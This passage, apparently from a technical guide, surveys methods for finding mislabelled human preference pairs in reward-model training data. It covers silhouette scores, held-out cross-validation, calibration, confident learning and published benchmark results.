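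Liu and colleagues show that if annotators are forced to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the reward model learns reward gaps between responses that are too small. They use the Rao-Kupper model, in which people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. If the threshold is set so that equal responses tie half the time, a true gap of 2 becomes a learned gap of about 1.6, and the silhouette score falls from 0.76 to 0.67. A larger true gap still gives a larger learned gap, so the ranking doesn't change.

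### Ratings from 1 to 5

Ratings, such as HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, raise a different difficulty, because the classes have an order that the silhouette score ignores. Suppose two responses both have a rating of 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Silhouette score | Average predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.07 | 4.06 |
| Response 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 2.50 |

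The silhouette scores are identical, although the best alternative is 5 for one response and 1 for the other. Neighbouring ratings could be excluded as alternative classes, because two careful people can easily differ over a 4 or a 5, so a low score caused by a neighbour is poor evidence of an error. But *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) argues that slips between nearby ratings are more likely than slips between distant ones. If so, excluding neighbours would miss many real errors, though they would be the less serious ones.

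Measuring the distance between ratings avoids the choice. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the given rating with the rating predicted by a model that did not train on that case. Response 1 is off by 0.06 and response 2 by 1.5. Models tend to predict middle ratings, which would make correct 1s and 5s look suspicious, so the method subtracts the average error for each given rating. Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi developed it for photographs of faces and retinas. It assumes that errors don't shift the average of a class, which may not hold for a group of lenient raters.

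If the ratings are only used to produce preferences, it may be simpler to screen the resulting pairs. A one-point error in one rating can turn a 4-to-3 preference into a tie, but reversing the preference takes an error of at least two points in one rating or one-point errors in both ratings.

### Tests on data with several classes

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compared several of these scores on five image datasets, four with naturally occurring or unexplained errors and one with artificial errors. They trained five types of neural network with five-fold cross-validation, so every score came from held-out probabilities. They judged errors against more careful labels. The table gives the AUROC for their most accurate network. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong label gets a worse score than a random correct one.

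| Score | Roman numerals | Food-101N | CIFAR-10N, high noise | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Normalised margin | 0.825 | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Confidence-weighted entropy | 0.837 | 0.923 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Entropy | 0.772 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.757 | 0.354 |

Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is, regardless of the given label, and it did badly overall. Confidence-weighted entropy, which Kuan and Mueller introduced, divides self-confidence by entropy. For two classes it ranks examples in the same order as self-confidence, so it adds nothing for preference pairs either.

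Self-confidence did better than the margin on the Roman numerals and on Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web. Both contain more images that fit none of the classes. If a picture of a shoe gets a probability of 0.01 for each of 100 dishes, its self-confidence is very low, but its margin and silhouette score are both 0. This should be less of a problem for preference pairs with a tie option, since one of the three labels should suit almost any pair.

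Kuan and Mueller did not test the silhouette score, but Pickler and colleagues tested its ranking under another name. Their "logit margin" is the difference between the raw outputs a network produces for two classes before turning them into probabilities. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on this difference, so it ranks cases exactly as the silhouette does, for any number of classes. With probabilities averaged over training, the following shares of wrong labels remained:

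| Dataset | Labels wrong at the start | Errors left, by self-confidence | Errors left, by silhouette order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, high noise | 40.2% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 33.1% | 35.1% |

The silhouette order was slightly better on three of the four datasets and worse on Food-101N. The margin followed the same pattern in Kuan and Mueller's comparison. The silhouette order had a much larger advantage on artificial errors that always replaced a given class with the same other class. On CIFAR-100, it left 17.7% of these errors in the data, compared with 41.4% for self-confidence. The networks had been trained on the labels they scored, so these figures don't measure how well a screen with held-out probabilities would work.

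The choice between these scores makes no difference for ordinary preference pairs, so Kuan and Mueller's finding about the classifier is more useful there. For any given score, a more accurate network was considerably better at finding errors. They also found that weighting all five networks equally often did worse than using the best network alone, but giving the better networks more weight avoided this.

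How well such a ranking works also depends heavily on the data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.981 for held-out self-confidence on CIFAR-10H, another relabelled version of the small photographs, and 0.925 on CIFAR-100N. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) ranked 40,000 scanned pages by a similar score and compared the ranking with a full review, which had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Of the worst-ranked 11.8% of pages, 34.5% to 40.0% had such a label, depending on the model. That is about three times the rate in the whole dataset, but a reviewer checking those pages would still have found most of them correctly labelled.

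## Getting probabilities from models that never saw the label

A reward model that trains on a wrong label may learn to predict it. Suppose a model trained on the rest of the data would give a mislabelled pair a reward gap of −2, which means a PAC of 0.88 and a silhouette score of −0.76. If the model also trains on that pair and memorises it, moving the gap to 2, the score becomes 0.76 and the wrong label looks like one of the more reliable labels in the dataset.

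Reward models can memorise quickly. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. A single pass does less damage because networks usually learn clean and simple cases before mislabelled ones (Fang, Chen and colleagues, *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, 2026). This may be why reward-gap filtering works at all, since Yeh and Li trained their models for one pass on the pairs they scored. Held-out scoring avoids the problem of not knowing how much of a wrong label a model has absorbed after that pass.

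### Cross-validation step by step

K-fold cross-validation gives every label a probability from a model that did not train on it:

1. Divide the pairs into K groups of roughly equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a reward model on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Use this model to compute the reward gap of every pair in the fold it did not see, and convert the gap into a probability for the given label.
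4. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting from a fresh model each time.
5. Collect the results. Every pair now has exactly one held-out probability, which gives its PAC and silhouette score.

Developers should use part of the training folds to make decisions such as when to stop training. If they instead pick the stopping point that best predicts the held-out fold, that fold's labels influence the scores used to check them.

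The closest published procedure for preference pairs is in Gao, Li and colleagues' *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). They split the data into random halves, trained a model on each half with direct preference optimisation, and used it to score the other half. They did this three times, training six models in all, and averaged the three held-out losses for each pair. For a single model, ranking pairs by held-out loss gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by silhouette score.

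Gao and colleagues treat a high loss as a sign that a pair is difficult, not that its label is wrong. When they flipped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, training on those pairs still hurt the language model. However, they ran this test on a small, high-quality dataset, and flipping 40% of it must have reversed many correct labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the few percent of pairs with the highest loss were mislabeled.

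### Which pairs belong in the same fold

Random folds are not enough if pairs share prompts or responses. For example, a dataset might have ratings like HelpSteer2's but three responses per prompt. If responses B and C deserve a 3 and response A deserves a 2, but A is mistakenly rated 4, the labels "A beats B" and "A beats C" are both wrong. A model trained on "A beats B" can memorise A as a good response and then favour "A beats C" when it scores the held-out fold. Keeping all pairs with the same prompt or response in one fold prevents this. Near-identical prompts and successive turns of one conversation should also share a fold.

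Several judgements of the same pair cause a similar problem. If MultiPref's four judgements per pair go into different folds, the model that scores one annotator's choice has trained on other annotators' choices for the same pair. Its probability then partly reflects their votes, which could be counted directly with less computation.

Splitting by annotator matters less, because a reward model isn't given the annotator's identity and can learn one person's misreading only through the content of the pairs. If that person labelled 5% of the pairs on every topic, other people's labels outweigh theirs. But if they labelled all the poetry prompts, a model trained on four fifths of those labels learns the misreading as a rule for poetry and gives the remaining fifth good scores. Putting all of this annotator's labels in one fold means they are scored by a model trained only on other people's labels.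 The drawbacks are that this model has no poetry in its training data, and that a valid minority taste also loses the training data that supported it.

Developers can't always keep each annotator's labels in one fold and also keep each prompt's labels in one fold. When several annotators judge each pair, shared prompts link one annotator to the next until the whole dataset belongs in a single fold. Developers can instead divide the annotators into five groups and the prompts into five groups, then score each of the 25 combinations with a model that saw no labels from that combination's annotators or prompts. Each model would train on about 64% of the labels. Training 25 models is practical only if they are small.

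### The number of folds and the cost

With K folds, each model trains on $(K-1)/K$ of the pairs, so training all K models takes K − 1 passes through the dataset. Going from two folds to five raises each model's share from 50% to 80% and the total training from one pass to four. Ten folds raise the share only to 90% and require nine passes.

Gao and colleagues' three rounds of half-splits take three training passes over the data, the same as one round of four folds. The half-splits give three probabilities per pair, each from a model trained on 50% of the data, while four folds give one probability from a model trained on 75%. Averaging the three makes a score depend less on any one split, but the larger training set should help with rare topics. Gao and colleagues found that using more models to rank the pairs improved the final language model, and they chose six to balance that improvement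 against compute.

For HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 training pairs, Yeh and Li's eight models took under 48 GPU-hours to train and under 16 to score the dataset. This gives a rough estimate of at most 6 GPU-hours per training pass and 2 per scoring pass.

| Procedure | Models | Training passes | Scoring passes | GPU-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Two folds, three times | 6 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
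| Five folds | 5 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Ten folds | 10 | 9 | 1 | 56 |

A cheaper option is to leave the language model as it is and train only a small "head" on its output. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, called features. A logistic regression then predicts the preference from the difference between the two responses:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)]\big)$$

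This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, so each fold fits only the weights $w$. Computing the features takes one pass, perhaps 2 GPU-hours given the figures above, and fitting the heads adds little time. In *Detecting noisy labels with repeated cross-validations*, Chen, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023) fitted such heads to fixed features of 50,000 photographs, and ten rounds of cross-validation took 3.5 minutes on one GPU.

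A head with a few thousand weights is also less able to memorise 130,000 pairs. But the features have to come from a model that never trained on the labels. If the head sits on top of a reward model fitted to the whole dataset, its probabilities aren't held-out, however the developers arrange the folds.

The disadvantage is lower accuracy, because a weak classifier contradicts correct labels on pairs that are too difficult for it. Gao and colleagues found that mathematical questions were often among the difficult pairs. The share of the data worth training on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. When they selected data for a 7-billion-parameter model using the smaller model's ranking, the results were slightly worse than with the 7-billion-parameter model's own ranking. It therefore seems sensible to start with a head and to fine-tune a whole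 model per fold only if that predicts held-out labels clearly better.

### Reward models trained elsewhere

An existing reward model can supply the probabilities without cross-validation, provided that its training data did not include the labels being screened. This can be hard to check for a public dataset, which may have entered the training data as part of a larger collection. Yeh and Li used six public reward models that they call "non-contaminated", but they don't specify which overlap they ruled out. Scoring HH-RLHF with all six took under 24 GPU-hours, about the same as five-fold cross-validation.

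They removed every pair on which most of the six models contradicted the label. On all four datasets, language models trained on the remaining pairs got a higher average reward than those trained after reward-gap filtering (7.29 against 6.33 on HH-RLHF, for example). The public models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of held-out scoring. The rewards came from another public reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six.

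Those tastes can differ considerably from the annotators'. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on pairs for which people had chosen a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the human choice in 74% of 195 coding pairs, and a public one in 57%. On mathematics the figures were 88% and 71%. Used as a screen, the public model would give a negative silhouette score to 43% of the human labels on coding, many of them because of its own poor fit rather than errors in the labels.

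*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several datasets with an independent reward model. The model quite often scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and in HelpSteer. Disagreements were less common on code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. Here too, either the label or the reward model could be wrong when they disagree.

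*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an intermediate approach for tens of millions of pairs. Its developers trained a separate reward model only on labels that people had verified. They kept an unverified pair if its label matched this model's prediction and also matched the prediction of either AI judges or their best current reward model. Such a model has not seen the unverified labels and learns the developers' own standard, but the verification costs money.

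### Errors that look like the rule

Cross-validation stops a label from influencing its own score, but similar errors in the training folds still affect that score. The piñata label, which favoured a description over instructions, may belong to such a group of errors. Suppose 30% of the labels on "how to" questions wrongly favour a description, and the model can recognise these questions. A well-fitted model gives the description a probability of 0.30, so a wrong label has a PAC of 0.70 and a silhouette score of −0.40. If 60% of the labels are wrong, the wrong ones score 0.20 and the correct ones −0.20, so the screen would flag the correct labels.

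Random errors are much less of a problem. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. But real errors may depend on what a pair contains. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models them with a flip probability that varies with the content and with how the two responses relate.

High accuracy on held-out labels doesn't rule out consistent errors. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (first published in 1999), warned that if the same process produced all the labels, a good cross-validation result may only show that the model has learned the process's errors. Finding these errors requires labels from another source, such as a verified sample. A reward model trained on other people's preferences can also help, because it is less likely to have learned the same errors.

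### From filters to repeated splits

Brodley and Friedl's method is an early form of the procedure above. They trained several kinds of classifier on all folds but one and used them to check the labels in the remaining fold. A majority filter marks a case as mislabelled if more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, and a consensus filter does so only if all of them do. They then removed the marked cases and trained a final classifier on the rest.

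The choice of filter affects how often screening discards correct labels and how often it misses errors. Suppose three classifiers make independent mistakes, and each has a 20% chance of contradicting a correct label and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one. The majority filter then discards 10% of the correct labels and misses 10% of the errors. The consensus filter discards under 1% of the correct labels but misses 49% of the errors. Real classifiers often fail on the same cases, which makes the two filters' results more alike.

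In two papers from 1996, Brodley and Friedl had found that removing mislabelled cases improved accuracy at noise levels below 40%. The later paper tested five datasets, including satellite measurements of land cover and records of bush fires, and found a benefit at noise levels up to 30%. These levels overstate the share of wrong labels, because the researchers only swapped labels between classes that people often confuse. In the land-cover data, a nominal noise level of 20% meant that 14.2% of labels were wrong. A decision tree trained on these labels was 75.9% accurate, and the majority filter raised this to 83.5%. With no added errors, the filter lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.7%.

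Newer methods repeat the cross-validation with many different splits. ReCoV, which Chen and colleagues developed with medical data in mind, records which cases were in the worst-performing fold each time. A wrong label makes its fold perform slightly worse, so over many splits mislabelled cases appear in the worst fold more often. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, ReCoV separated wrong from correct labels perfectly, both when 10% of the labels were flipped and when 20% were. Confident learning classified 97.1% of the labels correctly at 10% and 89.2% at 20%. But the features in this dataset almost completely determine whether a mushroom is poisonous, whereas two careful annotators can prefer different responses to the same prompt.

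ReCoV needs a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues ran it 4,000 times on a few hundred cancer patients, which raised a measure of how well a model ranked patients' survival from 0.550 to 0.635. At 24 GPU-hours of training per round, 4,000 rounds of five-fold cross-validation on HH-RLHF would take up to 96,000 GPU-hours. Their faster version, fastReCoV, keeps a running score for each case and tends to put suspect cases in the same fold, so their effect shows up sooner. In a version of CIFAR-10 where 9% of the labels were wrong, it found 93% of the real labelling errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the correct labels.

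Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, use random subsets instead. Each case enters a subset with probability $q$, independently of the others. The method measures the cross-validation error within each subset and gives every case the average error of the subsets that contained it. Subsets with a given mislabelled case contain slightly more noise on average than subsets with a given correct one. For a dataset of $N$ cases, the difference is about

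$$\frac{1-q}{(N-1)q+1}$$

The method estimates a cut point between the two groups and removes the worse half of the cases above it. It repeats this until the cross-validation error of the cases below the cut point stops falling.

On simulated data with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the method typically removed 85% to 95% of the wrong labels and kept at least 86% of the correct ones. With 40% flipped, it removed between 59.5% and 91.5% of the wrong labels, depending on the type of data. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, it reduced the noise level from 4.6% to below 0.9%.

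The subset method would be hard to use on a large preference dataset. With 1,000 cases and $q = 0.4$, the difference in noise is 0.0015, and the demonstrations use a million or more subsets to make it visible. With 160,000 pairs, the difference is about 0.000009. Both ReCoV and the subset method compute one error figure for each fold or subset, then use those figures to identify the cases responsible. Ordinary cross-validation provides a separate probability for each label, so it seems the better choice when training takes a lot of compute.

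### Calibration

Held-out probabilities can still be too extreme. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the training loss on the strongest preferences quickly fell to almost 0, which requires very large reward gaps. Suppose a model scores one response higher by the same amount in each of 1,000 pairs, and 80% of the labels agree with it. If the model is calibrated, the 200 opposing labels have a PAC of 0.80, so a cutoff of 0.90 flags none of them. If every reward gap is twice as large, their PAC is 0.94 and the same cutoff flags all 200, though many may be from annotators who honestly held the minority view.

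Label errors have the opposite effect because they shrink the reward gaps. If annotators mislabel a random 20% of clear-cut pairs, a model that matches the recorded labels gives each wrong label a PAC of 0.80. A cutoff of 0.90 would miss all of these errors.

Ranking pairs by score avoids the cutoff, but cross-validation combines scores from K different models, whose gaps may be on different scales. If the first fold's model is calibrated and the second fold's model doubles every gap, a pair in the second fold with a calibrated gap of −1.2 appears at −2.4 and looks more suspect than a pair at −2 in the first fold. Multiplying each model's gaps by its own constant $c$ corrects this, with $c$ chosen to make the labels of held-out pairs as probable as possible under $\sigma(c\Delta)$. A value of $c$ below 1 corrects overconfidence. This is Platt scaling without the usual added constant, which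 preference pairs do not need because swapping the two responses should exactly reverse the prediction.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tests whether calibration helps to find wrong labels. Chibane and colleagues used 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by simple rules, such as "a review containing 'pleasant' is positive", and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. They ranked the labels with four detectors, with and without calibration. One detector used held-out self-confidence, which gives the same ranking as the silhouette score on the 15 datasets with two classes. They then removed the worst-ranked cases, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

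Calibration lowered this loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector and the calibration method, and raised it on one to four. With the self-confidence detector and isotonic regression, a more flexible alternative to Platt scaling, the loss on Amazon reviews fell from 0.59 to 0.35, close to the 0.33 achieved by removing all the wrong labels and no others. The median reduction over all 19 datasets was only about 0.02.

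The calibration labels in these comparisons were clean. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training data, the detectors did about as well as without calibration. Chibane and colleagues' results therefore don't support their conclusion that calibration is consistently beneficial regardless of noise in the calibration labels.

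Calibration may also help less on preference pairs. Without it, the detectors tended to flag labels from the rarer classes too often, and calibration corrected this. Preference pairs have no such rarer class, since which response comes first is arbitrary. Rescaling a single reward model's gaps also leaves their order unchanged, so calibration can improve the ranking only when the scores come from several models, as in cross-validation.

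## Choosing which labels to flag and checking the flags

Ranking labels by silhouette score doesn't determine how many to flag. Each extra flag takes reviewers' time, or may lose a correct label if nobody reviews it. The simplest rule uses a fixed cutoff and flags every label that scores below 0. These are the labels that contradict the held-out model's predictions. A second rule flags the N lowest-scoring labels, where N is the number reviewers have time to check. (Yeh and Li's benchmark uses a version that flags a fixed percentage of pairs, choosing those with the smallest reward gaps.) A third rule, confident learning, derives its cutoff from the classifier's average confidence in each class.

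### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels (5%) are wrong and no pairs are contested. A model picks the truly better response 80% of the time, independently of the labelling errors. The fixed cut then flags 400 of the 500 wrong labels and 1,900 (20%) of the 9,500 correct ones, so only 17% of the 2,300 flags mark real errors. With a model that is right 65% of the time, 325 of 3,650 flags, or 9%, mark real errors.

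The share of flags that mark real errors is called precision. For an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a model accuracy $a$, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,\varepsilon}{a\,\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Precision reaches 50% only when the model errs as rarely as the annotators do, so if 5% of labels are wrong, the model must be 95% accurate. Models of human preferences are much less accurate than that. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on HH-RLHF that correctly predicted 72% of the test set's labels. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the model picked the truly better response about 74% of the time, and about 13% of the labels that conflicted with its predictions were wrong.

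Ranking helps because a model is more reliable on some pairs than on others. The 80% accuracy might break down as follows, with 5% of the labels wrong in every row:

| Model's confidence in its choice | Pairs | Silhouette score of contradicted labels | Wrong labels contradicted | Correct labels contradicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,000 | −0.90 | 190 | 190 | 50% |
| 80% | 3,000 | −0.60 | 120 | 570 | 17% |
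| 60% | 3,000 | −0.20 | 90 | 1,140 | 7% |

Reviewers with time to check 380 of the 2,300 flagged pairs would find 190 errors if they started with the lowest scores, compared with about 66 if they picked pairs at random.

By the same reasoning, if the reward gap against a single label has size $|\Delta|$, the odds that the label is wrong are $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{|\Delta|}$. At a 5% error rate, the label is more likely wrong than right only when the gap exceeds ln 19, or about 2.9, which corresponds to a silhouette score of −0.90.

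A better model can't remove this limit entirely. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an observer who knows the true reward gap and sees one annotator's choice. If the label had even odds of being reversed, the observer misjudges whether it is reversed with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2. They also prove that recovering every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires reward gaps on the order of $\ln n$. For 10,000 pairs that is about 9, a gap at which 9,999 people in 10,000 would prefer the same response.

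### How confident learning sets its cutoff

Confident learning allows for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. Pickler and colleagues describe the steps. The method first averages, over all cases labelled with a class, the probability the classifier gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold. A case then gets a "confident label" if its probability for some class exceeds that class's threshold. (If it exceeds several, the most probable class wins.)

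Take eight responses that annotators labelled safe or unsafe:

| Response | Given label | Probability of safe | Probability of unsafe | Confident label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | safe |
| 2 | safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | safe |
| 3 | safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | safe |
| 4 | safe | 0.30 | 0.70 | unsafe |
| 5 | unsafe | 0.20 | 0.80 | unsafe |
| 6 | unsafe | 0.30 | 0.70 | unsafe |
| 7 | unsafe | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
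| 8 | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 | safe |

The threshold for "safe" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The threshold for "unsafe" is the average of 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.50. A fixed cut would flag responses 4, 7 and 8. Confident learning leaves out response 7 because its 0.60 probability of being safe is below the 0.75 threshold.

A count matrix then compares the given labels with the confident ones:

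| | Confidently safe | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled unsafe | 1 | 2 |

The two cases off the diagonal, responses 4 and 8, are the suspected errors. To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row to sum to the number of labels in that class. The second row becomes 1.33 and 2.67, so the estimate is 2.33 errors in eight labels. Some versions of the method flag the off-diagonal cases, and others use the estimate to decide how many of the worst-ranked labels to flag.

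With preference pairs, the separate thresholds serve no purpose. A pair's class depends on the order in which its responses are stored. If that order is random, the average confidence is the same in both classes apart from chance, so there is only one threshold $t$, the average probability of the given label. Confident learning flags a pair when $1-p > t$, where $p$ is the given label's probability. Since the silhouette score is $2p-1$, this is the same as

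$$s < 1-2t = -\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average silhouette score of the dataset. An average of 0.40 gives a cutoff of −0.40. Confident learning on preference pairs is therefore a stricter version of the fixed cut, and it becomes stricter as the model fits the labels better.

The average silhouette score in the example with 10,000 labels happens to be 0.40, so the three rules compare as follows:

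| Rule | Flags | Errors found | Precision | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score below 0 | 2,300 | 400 | 17% | 80% |
| Confident learning (below −0.40) | 1,070 | 310 | 29% | 62% |
| Worst 380 | 380 | 190 | 50% | 38% |

Confident learning overestimates the number of errors in this example. It finds a confident label for 7,000 pairs, and 1,070 of these contradict the given label. That implies an error rate of 15%, which is three times the true rate. The estimate is too high because the method counts the model's confident mistakes as labelling errors. The same effect may have contributed to the 39% "noise ratio" that Pan and colleagues estimated for HH-RLHF.

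The worst-N rule seems best when people will check the flags, since it doesn't assume a particular number of wrong labels. Reviewers can also work down the list and stop when errors become too rare to justify the effort.

### Benchmarks of error detectors

Pickler and colleagues' benchmark covers 17 combinations of dataset and noise. In thirteen of them the researchers damaged the labels themselves, changing 20% or 50% of them either to a random other class or always to the same other class. The remaining four contain real errors. Every detector could flag as many labels as were wrong. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each detector missed:

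| Dataset and errors | Silhouette order, averaged over training | Silhouette order, held-out | Confident learning, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 7.2 | 10.9 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to one fixed class | 6.1 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9.0% real) | 23.4 | 29.9 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, high noise (40.2% real) | 12.6 | 15.7 | 27.8 |
| Clothing1M (38.3% real) | 28.4 | 30.5 | 41.6 |
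| Food-101N (18.5% real) | 35.1 | 47.2 | 66.3 |

The confident learning column shows the version that flags off-diagonal cases. The comparison is a little unfair to this version, because when it flagged too few labels, the benchmark filled the remaining places with randomly chosen ones. But it also did worse when both detectors flagged only as many labels as confident learning had chosen. On Food-101N, it then missed 68% of the errors, compared with 40% for the averaged silhouette order.

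The scores in the first column come from networks that trained on the labels they were scoring. Even without averaging, scores from such networks beat held-out scores in 13 of the 17 settings, which weakens the case for the proposal to use held-out probabilities. Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons: cross-validation leaves each model with less training data, and scores from different folds may be on different scales. Held-out scores did help on three tabular datasets where the networks had memorised wrong labels, as long as the scores came from a single point in training. On the mushrooms dataset, for example, they cut the missed errors from 2.7% to 0.9%.

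It is unclear how far this applies to reward models, because developers often train them for a single pass, which leaves little training history to average. A team that already saves scores during training could compare both versions on a sample of checked labels before it commits to cross-validation.

*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) tested three detectors on two sets of satellite and aerial images. The detectors were confident learning; the area under the margin (AuM), which averages over training the gap between the given class's score and the highest score of any other class; and TopoFilter, which keeps cases that form dense clusters with others of the same label. The researchers replaced 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels, either uniformly or with some confusions more common than others.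 The two datasets, four noise levels and three noise patterns made 24 settings, each run three times.

| | TopoFilter | AuM | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with the best precision | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Settings with the largest share of errors found | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Settings with the smallest share of errors found | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Confident learning was nevertheless the best of the three at estimating the overall amount of noise. It came closest in 12 of the 24 settings, and its average relative error was 6% on one dataset and 24% on the other. It did better here than in the worked example, where its estimate was a threefold overestimate, because these images are easy to classify. Networks trained on the clean labels were at least 90% accurate, so they made few mistakes that confident learning could count as labelling errors.

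In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise report that confident learning missed many errors in medical images but had higher precision. Confident learning's stricter cutoff would explain this. None of these three comparisons includes preference data, so they are better evidence of the rules' relative strengths than of the detection rates to expect.

### Why randomly flipped labels are easier to find

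Pickler and colleagues' benchmark includes two versions of CIFAR-10, which contain the same photographs and were scored by the same type of network. The held-out silhouette ranking missed 9.6% of the errors when half the labels were random, and 15.7% when 40% of the labels were real human errors. The gap was wider at lower error rates: the ranking missed 10.9% of the errors when 20% of the labels were random errors, and 29.9% when 9% were real ones. Part of that wider gap comes from the difference in error rate, because errors are harder to detect when they are rarer.

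A random flip is as likely to hit an easy case as a difficult one, and a good model assigns a very low probability to a wrong label on an easy case. People make more mistakes on difficult cases, where the model's probabilities are also closer to even. Pan and colleagues describe this pattern in preference data, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Suppose more of the 500 errors in the worked example fall on difficult pairs, with 50 in the group where the model is 95% confident, 150 in the middle group and 300 in the group at 60%. About 48 of the 245 lowest-scoring flags are then errors, a precision of 19% instead of 50%. Precision is 17% in the middle group and 14% in the last, so ranking hardly improves on the fixed cut.

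Real errors also tend to repeat the same confusion between classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that of the 3,878 pages wrongly labelled "letter" that reviewers could relabel, 84% were memos. A model trained on such labels learns the mistake and becomes confident in the wrong labels. The researchers therefore had people inspect all 400,000 pages instead of relying on confident learning or similar methods.

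Experiments on preference pairs have so far used randomly flipped labels, and even these were hard to find. Luo and colleagues divide the reward gaps by a measure of their spread, then compute a quantity they call "agreement", which has the same formula as the two-class silhouette score. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, their method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the others, and 91% of its flags were correct.

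They then flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 real comparisons and trained a language model on the set. This time the method flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others. Precision rose from 0.24 to 0.50 as flips became more common, and was about twice what random flagging would achieve. The model was trained on the same labels it was used to check, so this experiment doesn't test held-out scores. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have marked errors that were already in the data.

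*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates from the reward gap how likely each label is to be flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, its AUROC was 0.731, meaning that a flipped label received a higher estimate than an unmodified one 73% of the time. In a separate test on 8,000 held-out pairs, the same estimate had an AUROC of 0.779 for predicting which labels would conflict with an independent reward model's rankings. Such a conflict is much weaker evidence of a label error than a check of the label itself.

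### What checks of human feedback have found

Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the choices of eight public reward models. All eight disagreed with 7.1% of the labels, and between five and seven disagreed with another 18.7%. All eight agreed with only 37.1%. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labeled as better suggests asking the dog, and the other suggests a bed and some toys.

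Unanimous contradiction is a much stricter rule than a negative score from one model. Yeh and colleagues checked what it finds by drawing 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and asking three annotators to relabel them and explain their choices. They sorted the causes of unreliable labels into six types, shown here as percentages of three kinds of problem pair:

| Cause | All eight models and most annotators opposed the label | Most annotators found both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
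|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original annotator | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Subjective question | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9 | 36 | 4 |

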